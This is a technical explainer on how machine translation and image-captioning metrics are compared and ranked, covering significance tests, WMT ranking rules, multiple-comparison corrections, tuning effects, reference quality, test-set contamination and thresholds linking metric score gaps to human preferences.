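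The Williams test detects more differences between metrics in translation, where correlations with human judgements are higher. On WMT's 2019 German–English data, it found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, about ROUGE-1's level, only 3 pairs still differed significantly.

Paired tests can also detect differences between metrics whose confidence intervals overlap. Nearly all the metrics' intervals overlapped, yet for single summaries BERTScore was significantly better than every other metric on two of the three datasets.

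Deutsch and colleagues expect the results of PERM-BOTH to hold for new systems as well as new texts, but the way it shuffles scores gives reason to doubt this. Swapping individual scores between two metrics makes each one a roughly equal mixture of both. Averaged over thousands of texts, the two mixtures give each system almost the same score, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero even with only five systems. Almost any observed gap between the original metrics then looks significant, even though it might have been reversed with five other systems. High power doesn't rule this out, because the simulation measured how often the tests detected a real difference, not how often they reported a false one.

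### From tests to ranks at WMT

WMT uses PERM-BOTH to decide which metrics share a rank. Lavie and colleagues describe the 2025 procedure, which tests every pair of metrics with up to 1,000 shuffles and treats a p-value below 0.05 as significant. It checks the p-value after every 100 shuffles and stops early if the value is below 0.02 or above 0.50.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation. With 45 metrics and 20 translation systems, running 1,000 shuffles for every pair of metrics would require about 376 million p-values for the SPA of one language pair. The standard software takes 40 milliseconds per p-value, so this would take almost six months. The faster method of Thompson and colleagues would cut the time to about four hours, even without early stopping. Early stopping loses little accuracy. For example, a comparison with an exact p-value of 0.06 has only about a 1.5% chance of being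 stopped after the first 100 shuffles and declared significant.

The procedure then considers the metrics in order from the highest score to the lowest. Each metric joins the current group unless it differs significantly from at least one metric already in that group. If it does, it starts the next group. An invented example has four metrics and a p-value for each pair.

| Metric | Score | p against A | p against B | p against C | Rank |
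|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | – | – | 1 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.20 | – | – | 1 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.15 | – | 2 |
| D | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2 |

C starts a new group because it differs from A, so B and C get different ranks even though the test found no significant difference between them. Lavie and colleagues warn that this can happen, and Thompson and colleagues saw it several times when they ranked metrics by pairwise accuracy (PA). A metric's rank also depends on which others are included. Without A, B and C would share first place and D would come second.

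*DEEP* (2026), which describes a platform for running and comparing systems, tests only neighbours in the sorted list, and this creates the opposite problem. All four metrics in the example would share a rank because no neighbours differ significantly, even though A and D clearly do.

Two metrics can have the same published score but different ranks. At WMT25, COMET-22 and an entry called baseCOMET both scored 0.709 at the system level, but COMET-22 ranked 9th and baseCOMET 10th. At the segment level, both scored 0.539, but baseCOMET ranked 7th and COMET-22 8th. They are probably almost the same program, since the team behind baseCOMET built its main entry by rescaling COMET-22's scores.

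By WMT's rule, baseCOMET must have differed significantly from at least one of the two metrics at rank 9, COMET-22 and MetricX-25. If it differed significantly from COMET-22, the gap was under 0.001. A paired test can detect a gap that small when two metrics are nearly identical, as in the Williams example. So a difference in rank doesn't mean the gap is large enough to matter.

### Testing 990 pairs at once

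Forty-five metrics make 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs. If all the metrics were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would report about 50 differences. The number would be closer to 100 if a one-sided test, like the one Deutsch and colleagues describe, were always used to check whether the higher-scoring metric was better.

In practice, many metrics really do differ, so there are fewer false differences than if all the metrics were equal. Gao and colleagues (2026) found that SPA separated 306 of the 465 pairs of metrics in WMT's 2022 English–German data, but not the other 159. If the error rate is 5%, about 95% of the truly equal pairs should be among those 159. There would then be at most about 167 equal pairs, so at most about 8 of the 306 differences should be false.

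Even one false difference can wrongly start a new group. Ten equally good metrics make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level, about two of these pairs will differ significantly by chance.

Statisticians have several ways of correcting for this. All of them replace the threshold of 0.05 with stricter ones:

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%.
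- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests for the smallest, by one fewer for the next, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's, and it never finds fewer differences.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. With m tests, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the last one that passes, and accepts everything up to that point.

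Here is how they treat five invented p-values. Each cell gives the threshold and whether the difference counts as significant.

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.01, yes |
| 0.011 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | 0.013, yes | 0.02, yes |
| 0.020 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | 0.017, no | 0.03, yes |
| 0.045 | 0.05, yes | 0.01, no | 0.025, no | 0.04, no |
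| 0.300 | 0.05, no | 0.01, no | 0.050, no | 0.05, no |

With 990 pairs, Bonferroni's threshold is about 0.00005. WMT's 1,000 shuffles are too few to measure a p-value that small, which would take about 20,000 shuffles per pair. A gap between two metrics would have to be roughly 2.4 times as large as without the correction to count as significant. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same gap, WMT would need about 3.6 times as many rated segments.

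Holm would help only a little, because its threshold would rise only to 0.00013 even after it had accepted 600 differences. Benjamini–Hochberg would be much less strict, with a threshold of about 0.03 at that point, but it would allow up to 30 false differences among the 600. Its guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests, and these tests overlap because each metric appears in 44 of them. A version that is valid for any dependence would divide the threshold by about 7.5.

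Lavie and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons at WMT25. In their summarisation study, Deutsch and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction separately to each metric's comparisons with the others and marked the differences that remained significant. At WMT25, that would mean 44 tests per metric and a threshold of about 0.001. This would limit the chance of finding a false difference among any one metric's comparisons, but not across the whole table.

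### Picking a winner

The metric at the top of a table is usually there partly by luck. Suppose all 45 metrics have a true score of 0.750, and chance shifts each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.010. If the shifts were independent, the highest of the 45 scores would be about 0.772 on average, but the winner would score about 0.750 on new data. Real metrics are tested on the same texts and against the same raters, so their scores tend to shift together and the overestimate is smaller. An organiser can avoid the overestimate by choosing the winner on one part of the data and reporting its score on another.

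*Hy-MT3* shows how small the differences between top ranks can be. It compares Tencent's metric TransRubric with ten human annotators on 651 pairs of translations, using expert-revised scores as the standard. TransRubric came fourth of the 11 with an accuracy of 59.91% (390 correct pairs), behind annotators with 60.06% (391), 60.37% (393) and 61.29% (399), so a few pairs could have changed the order.

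A team that enters several versions of a metric has more chances to get a high score by luck. WMT25 allowed three entries per team. WMT26 allowed two and also converted entries from the error-marking task by default, although it planned to label these separately in the results. If a team enters three equally good versions, and chance shifts their scores independently by 0.010, the best score will be about 0.008 too high on average. The gain is smaller when the versions are nearly identical, because chance shifts their scores in almost the same way.

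Including many near-identical variants of a metric also increases the number of tests. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, criticised research on summarisation for using many variants of one metric without testing whether improvements were significant. A set of 192 variants makes 18,336 pairs, so over 900 would appear significantly different by chance at the 5% level if all the variants were equally good. Gao and colleagues removed three pairs of metrics with identical outputs from one of their datasets before counting differences.

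Until 2022, near-copies could also affect other teams' final scores, because WMT averaged each metric's ranks over many tasks. Two near-copies ranked just above a metric would push it down two places instead of one. Since 2023, WMT has averaged the scores themselves, which don't depend on the other entries.

### Missing languages

Comparing metrics by their average over languages is fair only if they all cover the same languages. WMT26 let teams skip language pairs, though they had to score every translation in the pairs they chose. A metric that skipped the hardest language could therefore get a higher average than if it had covered them all.

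| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Metric Q | 0.88 | 0.78 | – | 0.83 |

Q has the higher average, although P beats it in both languages they share. Counting Q's missing score as 0 would lower its average to 0.55, which is too large a penalty for a metric that trails P by only 0.02 in the shared languages. Assuming that Q would also trail by 0.02 in the third language gives it an average of 0.75, but nobody has tested that assumption. The safest comparison uses only the languages both metrics cover. At WMT25, three entries covered only three language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues left them out of the averages.

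PERM-BOTH swaps scores within a fixed set of languages, so even with complete data, a significant lead in the average may not extend to other languages.

### How researchers judge the meta-metrics

The number of differences a test finds also depends on the meta-metric. Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so researchers often judge a meta-metric indirectly, by its discriminative power (how many pairs of metrics it separates) and its ranking stability (how little its ranking changes with less data).

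Gao and colleagues used both in August 2026 to compare five system-level statistics, including their own prediction-powered saving ratio (PPSR), which estimates the share of human ratings a developer could save by also using the metric. The table shows how many different values each statistic took across the metrics in two WMT datasets, and how many pairs of metrics it separated.

| Statistic | 2022 English–German: distinct values (of 31) | Pairs separated (of 465) | 2023 Japanese–English: distinct values (of 35) | Pairs separated (of 595) |
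|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 31 | 355 | 35 | 389 |
| Spearman's ρ | 23 | 284 | 22 | 266 |
| Kendall's τ | 14 | 196 | 13 | 272 |
| SPA | 31 | 306 | 35 | 338 |
| PPSR | 31 | 412 | 35 | 500 |

They used PERM-INPUTS, with the same systems throughout. A separated pair is therefore one whose difference should hold for new texts from those systems.

To test stability, Gao and colleagues ranked the metrics again on random samples of 100 to 1,000 segments and compared these rankings with the one from the full data. PPSR was also the most stable statistic. But they caution that neither result means PPSR can replace the other statistics, because it measures something different.

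PPSR separated the most metrics in this comparison, but it can't distinguish a good metric from a reversed one because it squares a correlation. A metric whose score differences have a correlation of −0.6 with the raters' differences gets 0.36, the same as one with a correlation of 0.6. This makes sense when the goal is to save human ratings, since a developer who has some ratings can correct for a metric that is consistently backwards. But someone who used that metric alone would pick the worse system most of the time.

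A more extreme case is a statistic that ranks metrics by how closely their scores follow the length of the source text. It would probably separate most pairs of metrics and give a stable ranking from a few hundred segments, without any human ratings. More data would make the ranking more certain, but it would still be irrelevant. The stability test can't detect this problem because it compares each statistic's ranking with its own ranking on more data.

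Discriminative power is more informative when two statistics measure nearly the same thing. PA and SPA gave most metrics almost equal scores at WMT25, so the extra metric pairs that SPA separates are probably a real gain. The same reasoning isn't grounds for preferring Pearson's r to SPA, because r is much more sensitive to a single very bad system.

A better test of a meta-metric uses metrics whose correct order researchers already know. DiIanni and Deutsch checked whether Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) ranks sentinel metrics, which lack necessary information, below real ones. The damaged copies of ROUGE-1 could also be used this way. A good meta-metric should rank them below the original, and the more words a copy ignores, the lower it should rank. Such tests can expose a bad meta-metric, but only for the kinds of damage researchers include. They can't show which of two strong metrics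 is better when the two have different weaknesses, such as when one misses mistranslated names and the other misses clumsy grammar.

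## Can the choice of test data change which metric wins?

One metric's statistically significant lead over another can disappear on other data, because the ranking of metrics depends on the systems, references, languages and range of quality in the test set. One very bad system can dominate Pearson's r, and pairwise statistics such as soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) are also sensitive to the test data.

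### Systems tuned on a metric

Developers use metrics to build translation systems as well as to test them. They may filter training data with a metric, use its score as a reward during training, or generate many translations and keep the one that scores best. If the metric fails to penalize some kind of error, all three methods let that error through or even make it more common. The metric then scores the finished system too highly and agrees less with human raters.

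COMET-22's SPA at WMT25 rose when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. Most of the remaining systems were general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table also shows the effect on other metrics.

| Metric | SPA, all systems | SPA, without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
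| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

GPT-4.1's lead over COMET-22 halved, from 0.14 to 0.07. The sentinel, which ignores the source text, gained the most. Developers have little reason to tune a system on it, but it is the same kind of model as COMET-22 and has similar training data, so tuning on COMET probably raises sentinel scores as well. Part of the change may also come from having fewer systems with a different spread of quality. Removing the same number of systems at random would help to separate this effect from that of tuning.

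WMT's selection of systems may have made the problem worse. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, people usually rated 18 systems per language pair. These were the eight small open systems with the best automatic scores, then the highest-scoring of the remaining systems. For most languages, the automatic scores came from three trained metrics and two prompted language models, so a system tuned on any of them had a better chance of selection. Some participants had used the prompt for the language models as a reward in training. GPT-4.1's SPA may therefore fall in future years, as COMET's did in 2025.

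Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). At WMT24, a version of the translation model Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. It used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which generates candidate translations, scores each one against the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the best average score.

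Pombal and colleagues repeated this with a smaller Tower-v2 model and pools of 20 candidates. The table shows their English–Chinese results, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Metric used to choose the translation | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

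Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped to choose. Choosing with COMET-22 clearly raised COMET-22 scores but considerably lowered chrF scores. These scores can't show which metric is right, since chrF may be biased against good translations with unusual wording.

The effect was weaker when the metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or with COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. Each of these metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, but all three scored every filtered model above the one trained on random examples. A developer could conclude that filtering probably helped, but could not tell which filter was best.

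The usual advice to tune on one metric and evaluate with another doesn't help much if the two metrics have the same weaknesses. On the WMT24 system pairs that included Tower-v2, SPA was 0.828 for COMET (the metric used for tuning), 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for xCOMET.

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence. It then replaces COMET's real scores with its predictions. MintAdjust's SPA over all the Tower-v2 pairs was also 0.828, so it gained almost nothing there. When the pairs included only the strongest rival systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET scored 0.678.

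Leaving tuned systems out of a test makes sense when comparing general-purpose models. But a developer who tunes systems on COMET needs to know how well metrics judge those systems, and a ranking without them would be too optimistic.

### Poor references

A metric that compares translations with a reference can penalize a translation for being better than the reference. WMT's raters score the references along with the translations, without knowing which are which, so Lavie and colleagues could check how much this matters. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was alone in the top group. But it ranked 9th to 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th to 12th of 21 for Czech–German.

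The table shows how much each metric's average SPA differed between the two groups. A negative number means the metric did worse where the references were poor.

| Metric | Uses the reference | Change in SPA |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes, with the source | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| AyaExpanse-8B | no | +0.189 |
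| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |

Metrics that rely entirely on the reference lost the most. COMET-22, which also reads the source, lost much less.

The large gains at the bottom can't come from the references, because those models didn't use them. Language is a more likely reason, since the poor references happened to be in Russian, Chinese and German, which small language models handle much better than Estonian or Icelandic. The languages may therefore have affected the other metrics' results too. GPT-4.1 used no reference and lost 0.030, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. By that comparison, about 0.12 of chrF's loss would be due to the references, though this estimate rests on only three language pairs. Scoring the same translations against a good and a bad reference would be a cleaner test.

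This may also help explain why chrF and YiSi-1 did so well in 2025. In five of the 14 language pairs with references, raters ranked the references above every system, which is ideal for these metrics.

### Test data in the training set

A trained metric can also do well because its training data include test items with their human ratings, which it may have memorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, looked for this problem in metrics that score image captions.

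Zhang and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, each with its own training and test sets. The metric Polos was trained on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula and Pearl on Spica. File names differ between the collections, so they matched images using a hash, a short code that is the same for two images only if their pixels match. They counted a test item as a duplicate if a training set held the same image with exactly the same caption.

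| Training set | Share of Polaris test ratings | Share of Nebula test ratings | Share of Spica test ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

A looser search, which also found resaved images and nearly identical captions, raised the four large shares by less than one point. The human ratings were almost always the same in both places.

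To measure the effect, they retrained Pearl without the duplicates. Its Kendall's τ on the Polaris test set, multiplied by 100, fell from 61.32 to 57.61. Pearl ranked 12th among the 33 metrics in their comparison, but would have ranked first with the higher score.

Removing training data can weaken a metric for other reasons, so Zhang and colleagues also tested Pearl on images it had never seen. Pearl lost 6.4 points on the duplicated items and 1.2 on the unseen images. When they instead removed the same amount of similar data and left the duplicates in, Pearl kept its advantage on the duplicates. That advantage grew with each pass through the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, as expected if Pearl was memorizing ratings.

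The amount of overlap between training and test data doesn't by itself show how much a score is inflated. DENEB gained less than one point, although half of the Polaris test ratings were in its training data. One reason is that Spica stores each rating separately, so Pearl trained on a duplicated caption 6.4 times per pass on average, while DENEB trained on one only once. The type of model also matters, since a small neural network gained 8.4 points on the duplicates in Spica and a simple linear model gained only 2.1.

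The Polos, DENEB and Pearl papers each tested their own metric on data with almost no duplicates. The problem arises when someone compares metrics across collections, for example by using Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set.

The same mistake is possible in translation. MetricX-25 was trained on WMT ratings up to 2023, so testing it on the 2022 data would partly measure memorization. Official WMT results avoid this because nobody has the new ratings when teams submit their scores.

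The captioning test sets still didn't rank metrics reliably after duplicates were removed. Zhang and colleagues took the eight best metrics on each set, which make 28 pairs, and tested each pair for a significant difference, using a Holm correction. They found significant differences in 12 pairs on Polaris, 10 on Spica and only 1 on Nebula. On three older test sets, they found them in 12 to 20 pairs.

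The recent sets are large, but about a quarter of their ratings are the lowest possible score, mostly for captions that obviously don't fit the image. Zhang and colleagues show that τ is a weighted sum of two parts:

τ = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × τ_rest

Here AUC is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one, and τ_rest is τ among the acceptable captions only. On the Polaris test set, w₁ is 0.45 and w₂ is 0.55. The best metric, a prompted open model called InternVL3.5, had an AUC of 0.967 and a τ_rest of 0.33. Its τ was therefore about 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, and 70% of that came from separating the lowest-rated captions from the acceptable ones. Recent metrics do this almost equally well, so the differences in their τ come mostly from τ_rest.

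### Catastrophic and near-perfect translations

Translation test sets also mix very bad outputs with good ones, in proportions that vary by language. Some WMT25 outputs were in the wrong kind of Arabic, some were in a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and some were in Serbian written in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. The automatic scores that WMT used to select systems did not reveal these failures.

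The next table compares each metric's F1 (in per cent) for finding catastrophic translations, those rated below 10 out of 100, with its official system-level rank. Polyic-3 is a trained reference-free metric.

| Metric | System-level rank | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 3 | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| chrF | 4 | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| COMET-22 | 9 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
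| Polyic-3 | 14 | 81 | 67 | 33 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 18 | 84 | 58 | 55 |

COMETKiwi22 ranked near the bottom overall but detected catastrophic translations better than GEMBA-v2 did in all three languages. Someone who needs to filter out such translations would choose badly by following the official ranking.

The Arabic scores look high because catastrophic translations were common. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, a program that labels every translation catastrophic gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Nineteen of the 45 metrics scored exactly 76, which is probably what such a program would get. If so, p was about 61%. GEMBA-v2's score of 76 is therefore no evidence that it can detect these failures.

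The F1 of 17 for chrF in Serbian is puzzling, because a translation in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and chrF should easily detect it. The low score suggests that the wrong script explains only some of the catastrophic ratings.

Metrics have trouble telling good translations apart, as Sweta Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024). Later results from Pombal and colleagues suggest that the problem was serious for the metrics of that time. They computed SPA for all WMT24 system pairs that included Tower-v2, and then only for its pairs with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

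| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with the three strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

All five metrics lost at least 0.14. On the strong systems, chrF did worse than a metric with no preference between any two systems.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of comparing good systems in general, because Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its translations. If doing this raises a system's score by the equivalent of 2 points of quality, it changes the order only when the system is less than 2 points behind its rival. The same bias therefore causes more errors among systems of similar quality. Each language pair also had at most three strong rivals.

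### How accuracy varies with the systems compared

In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) propose testing metrics separately in each setting where people might use them, such as on the outputs of one system or on translations of similar quality. They call a metric's accuracy within one setting its local accuracy.

In an invented example, metric A is right 90%, 90% and 30% of the time in three settings, B is right 70% of the time in all three, and C is right 30%, 30% and 90% of the time. A and B have the same average, but B is safer for someone who doesn't know which setting they will face. C has the lowest average but is the best choice for the third setting.

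Human ratings for every setting would be expensive, so Deviyani and Diaz make pairs of outputs whose order they already know:

1. Take a system's output.
2. Damage it, for example by deleting a word, changing a name or adding "not".
3. Count the metric as right if it scores the original above the damaged copy.
4. Average the results over all the outputs in the setting.

Each translation was damaged in four randomly chosen ways, because a single kind of damage can be unfair to some metrics. ROUGE-1, for instance, ignores word order, so it gives a translation the same score after two words are swapped and never ranks the original above the altered version.

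The translation data had more than 150,000 outputs from 62 systems, scored by 14 metrics. Each metric's accuracy varied significantly from system to system, and so did the ranking of the metrics. With so many outputs, even tiny differences are statistically significant, but some metrics appear to have been much more stable than others. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as accuracy varies more between systems, was about 700 for COMET and 19,900 for BLEURT.

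The order of the metrics also changed in a second task, where the outputs were ranked lists of films from 21 recommendation programs. In speech recognition, accuracy varied between speakers, but the order of the metrics hardly changed. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because a recording usually has one correct transcript, and the usual metrics all measure distance from it in similar ways.

For translation, local accuracy rose steadily with the quality of the original output. This is compatible with the finding that metrics do worse on good systems, because the two tests involve different comparisons. Damaging a good translation creates an obvious difference that damaging a bad one may not. Pombal and colleagues compared good systems with each other, where the differences are small. Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge that a strong system would rarely make an error as crude as a missing word.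 Their method can therefore show that a metric misses simple errors, but a high local accuracy doesn't show that the metric can rank two strong systems correctly.

### Reading a published ranking

A metric's published rank is an average over one set of systems and languages, so it is most useful to someone whose data are similar. The rank is stronger evidence if it stays the same when the data change. GPT-4.1 came first at the system level at WMT25 and was still first without the tuned systems, and its score fell by only 0.030 where the references were poor. YiSi-1 and chrF shared fourth place, but they are unlikely to do as well for a user with mediocre references.

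Users can also check a ranking with WMT's public data. Someone choosing between strong English–Czech systems could recompute SPA for that language pair without the weak systems. However, this leaves less data. Eighteen systems make 153 system pairs, but the best five make only 10, so one or two close pairs could decide which metric comes first. A metric that does well on several relevant subsets is a safer choice than one that wins on a single small subset.

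## What does a metric's verdict tell someone choosing between two systems?

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, COMET agreed with Microsoft's raters on 83.4% of system pairs. That average covers both large and small score differences, so a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust COMET when a new model scores half a point above the old one. The developer needs to know how often raters agree with COMET when the difference is about that size.

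### How often raters agree with a given lead

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated this from an extended version of the Microsoft data, with 6,530 pairs of systems:

1. For each pair, take the gap between the two systems' average metric scores.
2. For each size of gap, find the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and compute pairwise accuracy on them.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the results: accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−bx)), where x is the gap, and a and b are constants for each metric.

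The table shows the score gap at which each metric reaches a given accuracy. Scores for the COMET family are multiplied by 100. A dash means that the metric never reaches that accuracy at any gap.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | – |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
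| xCOMET XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 2.74 |

The curve is least reliable for small gaps. At a gap of zero, the formula gives an accuracy of a/2, where a is the accuracy the curve approaches for very large gaps. BLEU's thresholds imply that a is about 0.89, so its curve starts at about 44%, but accuracy should be at least 50% even when the metric scores two systems equally. The gaps listed for low accuracies are therefore probably too large.

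Kocmi and colleagues claim that a lead of 0.56 on COMET-22 is about as reliable as a lead of 2.34 on BLEU, but they don't promise that the COMET-22 lead is right 80% of the time everywhere. When they tried the thresholds on 1,414 pairs from WMT's 2022 and 2023 tasks, COMET-22 did better than predicted and an older reference-free version of COMET did much worse. Accuracy also fell over time within the Microsoft data. COMETKiwi22 was right on 84.3% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023, possibly because the newer systems were closer in quality.

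The relationship between the two systems matters even more. When one system was an improved version of the other, raters preferred the one with a 2-point BLEU lead about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. Some of this difference may arise because Microsoft used BLEU to decide which of its own models raters would see. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that nobody should compare unrelated systems with BLEU or chrF. That advice fits poorly with the WMT25 results, where chrF shared fourth place among metrics even though most of the systems came from different teams.

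With enough text, almost any gap between two systems' metric scores becomes statistically significant, including one too small for readers to notice, so a significance test on those scores can't replace these thresholds. When Kocmi and colleagues used COMETKiwi22 to score three pairs of systems from WMT's 2023 task on increasingly large samples, the gap between the systems stayed roughly constant while the p-value kept falling. They still recommend testing, particularly for small gaps, which can easily be due to chance.

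### Two cutoffs for the same metric

Pairwise accuracy counts a pair as right or wrong even when the raters could hardly separate the systems. Chi-kiu Lo, Rebecca Knowles and Cyril Goutte avoided this in 2023 by relating the difference between two systems' metric scores to the p-value of the human ratings. According to Kocmi and colleagues, Lo's team found that even a difference of 2 BLEU points did not reliably match a human preference, but the team's method did not penalize a metric for favouring the wrong system.

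Lavie and colleagues applied a version that does consider direction to the WMT25 data, pooling the 14 language pairs with references:

1. For each pair of systems, run a one-sided paired t-test on the human scores of their segments.
2. Record whether the human difference is significant (p below 0.05), along with the metric's gap for the same pair.
3. Fit an isotonic regression, which estimates the probability of a significant human difference for each gap.
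4. Find the smallest gap at which that probability reaches 80%.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose five pairs of systems have metric gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and the human difference is significant for the gaps of 2, 4 and 5. With 1 for significant and 0 for not significant, the results are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The curve may not fall from 1 to 0, so the method replaces those two values with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The 80% cutoff would be 4 points, the smallest gap at which the curve reaches at least 0.8.

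Lavie and colleagues then repeated the analysis, using the significance of each metric's gap instead of the raters'. They tested significance by resampling the segments and fitted a second curve to the results.

| Metric | Gap for a significant human difference | Gap for a significant metric difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.0078 | 0.0013 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
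| COMETKiwi22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Source-only sentinel | none | 0.00 |

The numbers in a column depend on each metric's scale, so GPT-4.1's value of 6.1 does not mean it is less reliable than BLEU. Within a row, the human cutoff is three to ten times the metric's own cutoff.

The two cutoffs differ because one concerns BLEU's scores on new texts and the other concerns agreement with raters. If a system's BLEU lead is significant, it would probably also score higher on another sample of similar texts. Whether raters would prefer it too depends on whether BLEU measures what they value, and resampling BLEU's scores can't show that. A lead of 1.5 BLEU points is well above BLEU's own cutoff but only half the human one. The source-only sentinel is the extreme case because it gives every translation of a text the same score. Its gap between any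 two systems is always zero, so it has no human cutoff, and its metric cutoff of 0.00 is an artefact.

Human ratings are also noisier than metric scores, which raises the human cutoff. With more ratings per system, smaller differences in quality would be significant and the cutoff would fall. A lead of 2 BLEU points at WMT25 is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, but not evidence that the systems are equal. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the cutoffs to justify skipping significance tests or human evaluation.

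Conversions between metrics don't carry over well from one dataset to another. In Microsoft's data, a lead of 3.0 on BLEU was about as reliable as a lead of 0.7 on COMET-22. At WMT25, the matching COMET-22 lead was 1.7 on the same scale. COMET-22 performed unusually badly that year, partly because some developers had tuned their systems on similar metrics, so its leads were less reliable.

### Filtering translations and picking the best one

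People who use a metric on single translations face a similar problem. If a company discards every translation that scores below 0.80, it can't tell from a correlation how much bad text will get through. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, proposed reporting two measures that are more direct: precision, the share of kept translations that are good, and recall, the share of good translations that the filter keeps.

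They combined the two in a score that gives more weight to precision, on the grounds that bad text in a training set does more harm than a lost good sentence:

F = 1.5 × precision × recall / (0.5 × precision + recall)

Suppose 60 of 100 translations are good, and a filter keeps 70, of which 50 are good. Its precision is 71%, its recall is 83% and its F score is 0.77. A filter that kept all 100 would have a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and an F score of 0.75. An F score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the share of good translations in the data.

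Perrella and colleagues used WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data and called a translation good if its MQM penalty was at most 4, which rules out any major error. With the best threshold for each metric, F-scores ranged from 0.76 for BLEURT-20 to 0.82 for GEMBA-MQM. For nearly perfect translations, with a penalty of at most 1, the highest F-score was 0.68, from xCOMET. The metrics' mistakes were mostly mild, since the bad translations that the best metrics accepted had about three minor errors too many. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* also found that metrics often misjudge translations in which raters marked no errors.

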